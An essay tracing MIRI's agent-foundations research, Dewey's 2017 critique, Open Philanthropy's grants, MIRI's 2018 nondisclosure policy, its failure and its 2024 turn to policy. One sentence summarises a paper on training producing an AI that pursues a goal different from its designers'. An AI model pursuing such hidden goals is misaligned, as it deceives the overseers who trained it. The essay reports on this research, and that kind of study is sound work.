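These are judgments, not calculations. In his section headings, Dewey tentatively gave a 25% chance that HRAD is applicable and a 75% chance that other research looks more promising. Multiplying the first figure by the 25% chance that other research does not look more promising gives about 6%. That calculation would also be wrong in principle, because the two questions may be connected. For example, a discovery that learned reasoning is unreliable might also make formal theory more useful. Dewey let MIRI's optimism raise his estimate too, because he respected its staff and thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they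 were closer to the truth than he was.

Even at 10%, he was keen to fund some HRAD work because other funders were likely to neglect it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### The replies

In the comments under Dewey's essay, Soares agreed with most of the summary but disagreed that minor mistakes lead straight to catastrophe. He expected that a seriously flawed AI design would usually either fail to work or be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. He worried that they then wouldn't know how to fix it. He compared this with a small decision about how the C programming language marks the end of text, which was still causing security holes decades later.

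Dewey had asked for a case in which a complete description of an AI system had made a real one work better or more safely. Soares said AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to compare HRAD with the basic theory of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl, known for his work on causation, and pointed out that Bayesian arguments help people design machine learning methods. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks basic theory never matters in AI, but a weaker answer to Dewey's request.

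Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory himself, questioned the comparison with learning from humans. He thought Christiano's version might look better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it, and guessed that it had received less than a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's approach. Christiano replied that his ideas were more concrete and so easier to attack, and that many of their problems would come up for MIRI too. Dewey said he found Christiano's reasons easier to follow.

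Dai also noticed that all four technical advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured it as a route to alignment. If they shared a blind spot, their opinions were weaker evidence than four independent ones. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, so at least one advisor knew HRAD first-hand.

### Four different cases for HRAD

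Some of the disagreement arose because people meant different things when they said HRAD would help. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments that earlier discussions had often conflated.

| Argument | What HRAD has to produce | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight useful for safety | It may also speed up the development of dangerous AI |
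| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agents, with or without an exact theory | A loose theory may be too far from real systems to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | The same, with a more demanding goal |

"Deconfusion" is MIRI's word for research meant to let people think about a topic without talking nonsense. Rice and Manheim read Dewey as attacking precise specification, or possibly prediction, on the grounds that even an exact theory might not help with real systems. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, and they quote Soares's side of the exchange in support of deconfusion. So Dewey may partly have been criticising a promise that MIRI hadn't made. Deconfusion is a more modest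 promise, but it is much harder for donors to check whether a group of researchers has become less confused than whether a theory works on a real system.

### Dewey's premises in 2026

The AI systems of 2026 bear mainly on Dewey's first and third doubts. They grew out of machine learning, where he had thought HRAD least likely to apply. The evidence on learning from humans is mixed. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' specifications, but they haven't improved enough to match the higher stakes. *What just happened?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that "pragmatic" alignment research helped the three leading companies push towards artificial general intelligence, a drawback that Dewey's comparison left out. None of this settles whether mature HRAD would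 have helped, because nobody has produced it.

### The October 2017 grant

A few months after Dewey's essay, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The yearly amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the 2016 grant. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year, and MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere.

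One reason for the increase was unrelated to MIRI's research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in AI safety and worried that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several more and was less worried about this.

The other reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The reviewer had an outstanding reputation in the field, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors also considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was valuable.

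How much one enthusiastic review is worth as evidence depends on how many people read the paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a qualified reader has a 30% chance of being enthusiastic about valuable research and a 5% chance otherwise. If Open Philanthropy asks one person and that person is enthusiastic, the likelihood ratio is 6. If ten people read the paper and Open Philanthropy learns only that at least one was enthusiastic, the ratio falls to about 2.4, because there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten readers would be enthusiastic even about poor research. If it also learns that the other nine were unimpressed, the ratio is about 0.4, which counts against the research. Open Philanthropy doesn't say in the grant announcement how many people had read the paper.

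The advisors mostly doubted that the agenda would reduce AI risk, whereas the review was mainly evidence about the technical quality of MIRI's output, which Open Philanthropy had separately found hard to judge. A single well-qualified admirer is substantial evidence of quality, because it refutes the suspicion that no leading researcher would think highly of the work. The review also concerned a stronger result than the papers behind the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student. The review is much weaker evidence on whether logical induction would ever make an AI safer. Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't generally make such a grant based on one review, and that it had also given weight to MIRI's history, distinctive perspective and thoughtfulness about the problem.

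Open Philanthropy now saw much stronger support for the claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other safety research. This case for the grant could hold even if the research would probably not be useful. For example, a project with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of benefit is worth twice as much on average as one that is certain to produce 5, even though the first will probably produce nothing. An unusual approach is also valuable because it may succeed where the others fail for a shared reason.

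A chance of around one in ten is large enough for evidence to raise or lower it, and the review did raise it. This argument therefore differs from the one Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, which relied on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. But Dewey's 10% assumed that HRAD had already reached maturity. If the chance of reaching maturity in time were 20%, again an invented figure, the chance of a benefit would be only 2%, and a single grant could account for only part of that.

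Lewis lost his $1,000 bet with Shulman because of the new verdict. The winner could choose a charity to receive the money, and Shulman chose MIRI. Lewis had always been more worried about the quality of MIRI's output than about its relevance to AI risk, and Open Philanthropy had changed its mind most about quality.

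## Unpublished research and its outcome, 2018 to 2026

The logical induction paper had changed Open Philanthropy's mind about MIRI because a respected outsider could read it. But in November 2018 MIRI stopped releasing most of its work. Soares announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety (MIRI, 2018).

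Some work stayed public, including *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant and Abram Demski published that autumn and which introduces the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Agent foundations research continued alongside the newer projects, and several researchers kept posting their ideas online. But MIRI (2020) explained that the policy also covered most of the research outside those projects, and that the public part was not representative of the whole.

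MIRI's largest unpublished programme was a set of research directions it began in 2017, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Modern AI systems mostly learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting network may work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted a new foundation for AI that would be as broadly applicable as gradient descent but produce systems that people could understand and direct. It didn't expect to match gradient descent for speed or convenience. Its programmers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a language with close ties to mathematical logic. MIRI described these aims publicly but kept the technical details private.

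### What MIRI was trying to produce

The research was supposed to produce deconfusion, which Soares illustrated with infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty the puzzles no longer confused him, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He wasn't a better mathematician than Georg Cantor, who helped create those concepts, but he could learn them from others.

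He valued logical induction for the same reason. The particular algorithm interested him less than the fact that MIRI could now write down a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, when a few years earlier it couldn't write down any.

This goal made MIRI hard to judge even before it stopped publishing. Soares conceded that, for now, people would have to recognise deconfusion mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

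### The case for withholding it

MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining results took time away from finding them. It also thought outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. Soares compared these ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. But the comparison also supports publishing, because by MIRI's account Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday.

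A second worry was that ideas about aligning AI might also make AI more powerful. Soares contrasted two kinds of discovery. His example of the first was interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. If the side of a square is between 2.0 and 2.1 metres, for example, its area is between 4.00 and 4.41 square metres. The method guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed, but it doesn't make the calculation any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, he argued, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

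Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't sort photographs of cats by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A good theory of alignment might lead to more capable AI in a similar way, perhaps five or ten years later, and Soares saw no reliable way to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make. He therefore favoured caution and possibly very long delays.

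He accepted that this worry mattered less if deep learning was already close to human level, since MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence the field. His colleagues disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI came soon.

Some of MIRI's researchers noticed that the worry also made them avoid ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming for longer at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. The benefit is plausible, but these reports describe how the work felt and don't show that the retreats produced better results.

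MIRI expected the policy to reduce feedback from other scientists, give it fewer chances to try out possible recruits, and make it harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it was less short of money, so it mattered less if donors found its work hard to judge.

### What donors could still go on

Under the policy, MIRI's short list of papers was no longer evidence for or against the quality of its work, and donors had to decide whether they could judge the research by anything else.

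Larks published a yearly comparison of AI safety groups' research with their budgets, and already thought MIRI had produced little in 2017, counting only finished papers. Several of that year's papers mainly explained older ideas more clearly, and much of the new work was in technical posts on MIRI's research forum. Larks still made a significant donation to MIRI that year.

Larks had donated to MIRI for many years and considered its work groundbreaking, but stopped after MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy. MIRI had published essentially nothing in 2018 apart from a few expository pieces, and Larks felt unable to keep giving in good faith without disclosure. Larks thought the researchers might have found nothing worth publishing, or might be enjoying the belief that they had exciting secrets. Larks also recognized that donors who refuse to fund secret work put pressure on honest researchers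 to reveal dangerous ideas for money. MIRI's large budget and reserves were a further reason to give elsewhere.

A MIRI-funded researcher replied that donors can judge a group by its public output even if it also has unpublished output. This works if the donor treats the public work as the minimum the group has produced and asks whether that work alone would justify the whole budget.

By 2019 MIRI's small published output was respectable. MIRI (2019) listed *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors including Garrabrant, which explains how training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein. Riedel and Deibel later ranked MIRI third among organisations for citations in technical AI safety from 2016 to 2020, though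 that period begins before the policy. But MIRI was spending about $6 million in 2019. Larks admired the little it released but declined to give in 2019 and 2020, because MIRI was a large organisation and had gone for years without tangible evidence of its main work.

Donors could also treat MIRI's past successes as a substitute for published results. Its researchers had produced logical induction, which a leading outsider admired. This was some reason to trust them with secret work, especially since MIRI described the new research as approaching the same sort of problem from new angles. But the new programme relied much more on programming, and a success from 2016 becomes weaker evidence each year.

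A group can also reveal a good deal about secret research by forecasting its progress. It can name a milestone and a date without explaining the method, and later report whether it reached the milestone. MIRI made forecasts, but the precise ones were about staff and money.

| MIRI's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017: about ten new research staff within two years | Eight more, with a ninth due two months later |
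| 2018: spending of $4.4–5.5 million in 2019 | About $6 million |
| 2019: spending of $6.4–7.4 million in 2020 | Slightly more than $7.4 million |
| 2019: exciting research results "reasonably soon" | Leaders gave up on the main programme a year later |

MIRI's forecasts of staff and spending were fairly accurate, which shows that it could carry out a plan to grow. Its research forecast had no date or specific result, so donors could not tell that it had failed until MIRI said so.

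The 2018 announcement made one specific claim about research. Soares said that while working on the new directions he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is closely related to the HOL paper's question of how a program can trust its successor. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." The paper would have been useful evidence, since experts could have checked the proof without learning anything else about the secret work. MIRI's lists of its main write-ups for 2019 and 2020 don't include such a paper.

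Confidential review would probably have been the best substitute for publication. Christiano and Dewey had set a precedent by reading MIRI's logical induction work for Open Philanthropy before its release. Larks suggested that large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to smaller ones, but knew of no such arrangement. A reviewer would have had to keep the research secret and be independent enough for other donors to trust. Few people understood MIRI's research well, and many of those who did had worked with MIRI or received money from it.

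### The funders who stayed

In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the three-year grant from 2017. That figure includes money it added in November. It saw the basic arguments for and against MIRI much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. The grant page has no assessment of the unpublished research. The grant shows that the committee still thought MIRI worth funding, but small donors couldn't tell whether any member had seen evidence that the donors hadn't.

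MIRI's total support grew under the policy. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from other contributors. Smaller donors gave less than MIRI had hoped. Its December 2019 fundraiser aimed for $1 million and raised $601,120, including matching funds, from more than 250 donors, according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Many of those who didn't give may have shared Larks's reasons, but the fundraiser could have missed its target for other reasons.

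### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In 2018 nobody at MIRI expected the new research to reach a dead end soon, and some hoped it might eventually open a way to attack every basic alignment problem. A year later Soares reported that progress had been slower than he expected, and he was disappointed not to have more exciting results. He still thought the work was on a productive track, because he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. He gave the example of realising that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated.

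Larks gave this report little weight, arguing that differences between organisations' accounts of themselves mostly reflect how optimistic or salesmanlike they are. A reader replied that a charity has little reason to exaggerate its disappointments, especially when asking for money. Both points are fair, but they apply to different parts of the report. Admitting disappointment went against MIRI's interest, so that part deserved to be believed. The sense of steady progress was probably sincere too, but it turned out to be a poor guide to whether the programme would succeed.

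In December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The work was moving too slowly given how soon powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, some turned to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the project. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory.

The verdict did not cover agent foundations. In the same announcement, MIRI named two public projects from that year as its most interesting. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide up the same situation, rather than as fixed. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning spreads probability over a list of possible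 worlds and can go badly wrong if the real one isn't on it.

Soares gave three possible reasons for the failure: MIRI had carried out the research badly, the subject was inherently difficult, or the theory was flawed. He didn't know which was right, even though he had helped to start the programme, had led the organisation throughout and could read every result. Donors had been trying to choose between much the same explanations since 2012, and many assumed that someone with full access to the work would know the answer. Soares's uncertainty makes it less likely that publication alone would have settled the question, although outside experts might have found a flaw that MIRI's own staff had missed.

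### How much the failure counts against MIRI

MIRI's defence was that researchers with a deadline should drop an approach that is moving too slowly and look for a better one. Failure is common in ambitious research, so one failed programme is only weak evidence of incompetence. MIRI also admitted the failure within about four years, when it could have kept reporting steady progress that outsiders couldn't check. The admission was less risky than it would have been in a year when MIRI needed money more, since it already had strong support and wasn't holding a fundraiser that winter. But MIRI also told donors that it would make its case to them again only once its plans were firmer, which a group that mainly wanted to protect its income would not do.

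Secrecy weakens this defence in one respect, because it limits what others can learn from the failure. In 2019 Larks didn't hold disappointing experiments against Ought, another alignment group, because negative results are valuable and progress in a difficult field may come from long shots. But Ought had described its experiments in public. In its announcement, MIRI repeated the general aims of the 2017 directions but didn't say what its researchers had built or where they got stuck. Other researchers who wanted an alternative to gradient descent learned that a capable team had lost hope, but not which ideas to avoid. MIRI spent about $17 million on all its activities from 2018 to 2020, and this programme was its largest focus.

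The news that the secret research had failed changed Larks's opinion very little, because Larks had never given that research much credit. Larks reported in 2021 that most of MIRI's engineers had left. A donor who had relied on MIRI's optimism had more to reconsider. By then small donors had little influence over MIRI, because large gifts of cryptocurrency had brought its cash and pledges to about $30 million, roughly five years of spending. MIRI again held no fundraiser.

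### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and arguing in public with other alignment researchers, while supporting its older research on a smaller scale. In early 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better.

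Bourgon gave two main reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. The public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Bourgon heard the majority leader open by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

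This judgment was broader than the one in 2020. MIRI said that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI's theorems could still be correct and its concepts useful, since a result can be a real advance but far too small, or too late, for the purpose donors funded.

One staff member dissented in the announcement itself, and thought research was still what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term. This person wanted more experiments and technical work on safety standards, which might persuade AI companies and government scientists better than philosophical arguments. Many outside readers welcomed the change, but one feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and discourage people from doing technical research.

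The agent foundations team left MIRI later in 2024, and its members continued their work independently. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that calls for an international halt. The leading AI systems of 2026 still learn by gradient descent, the method that MIRI's secret programme had tried to replace.
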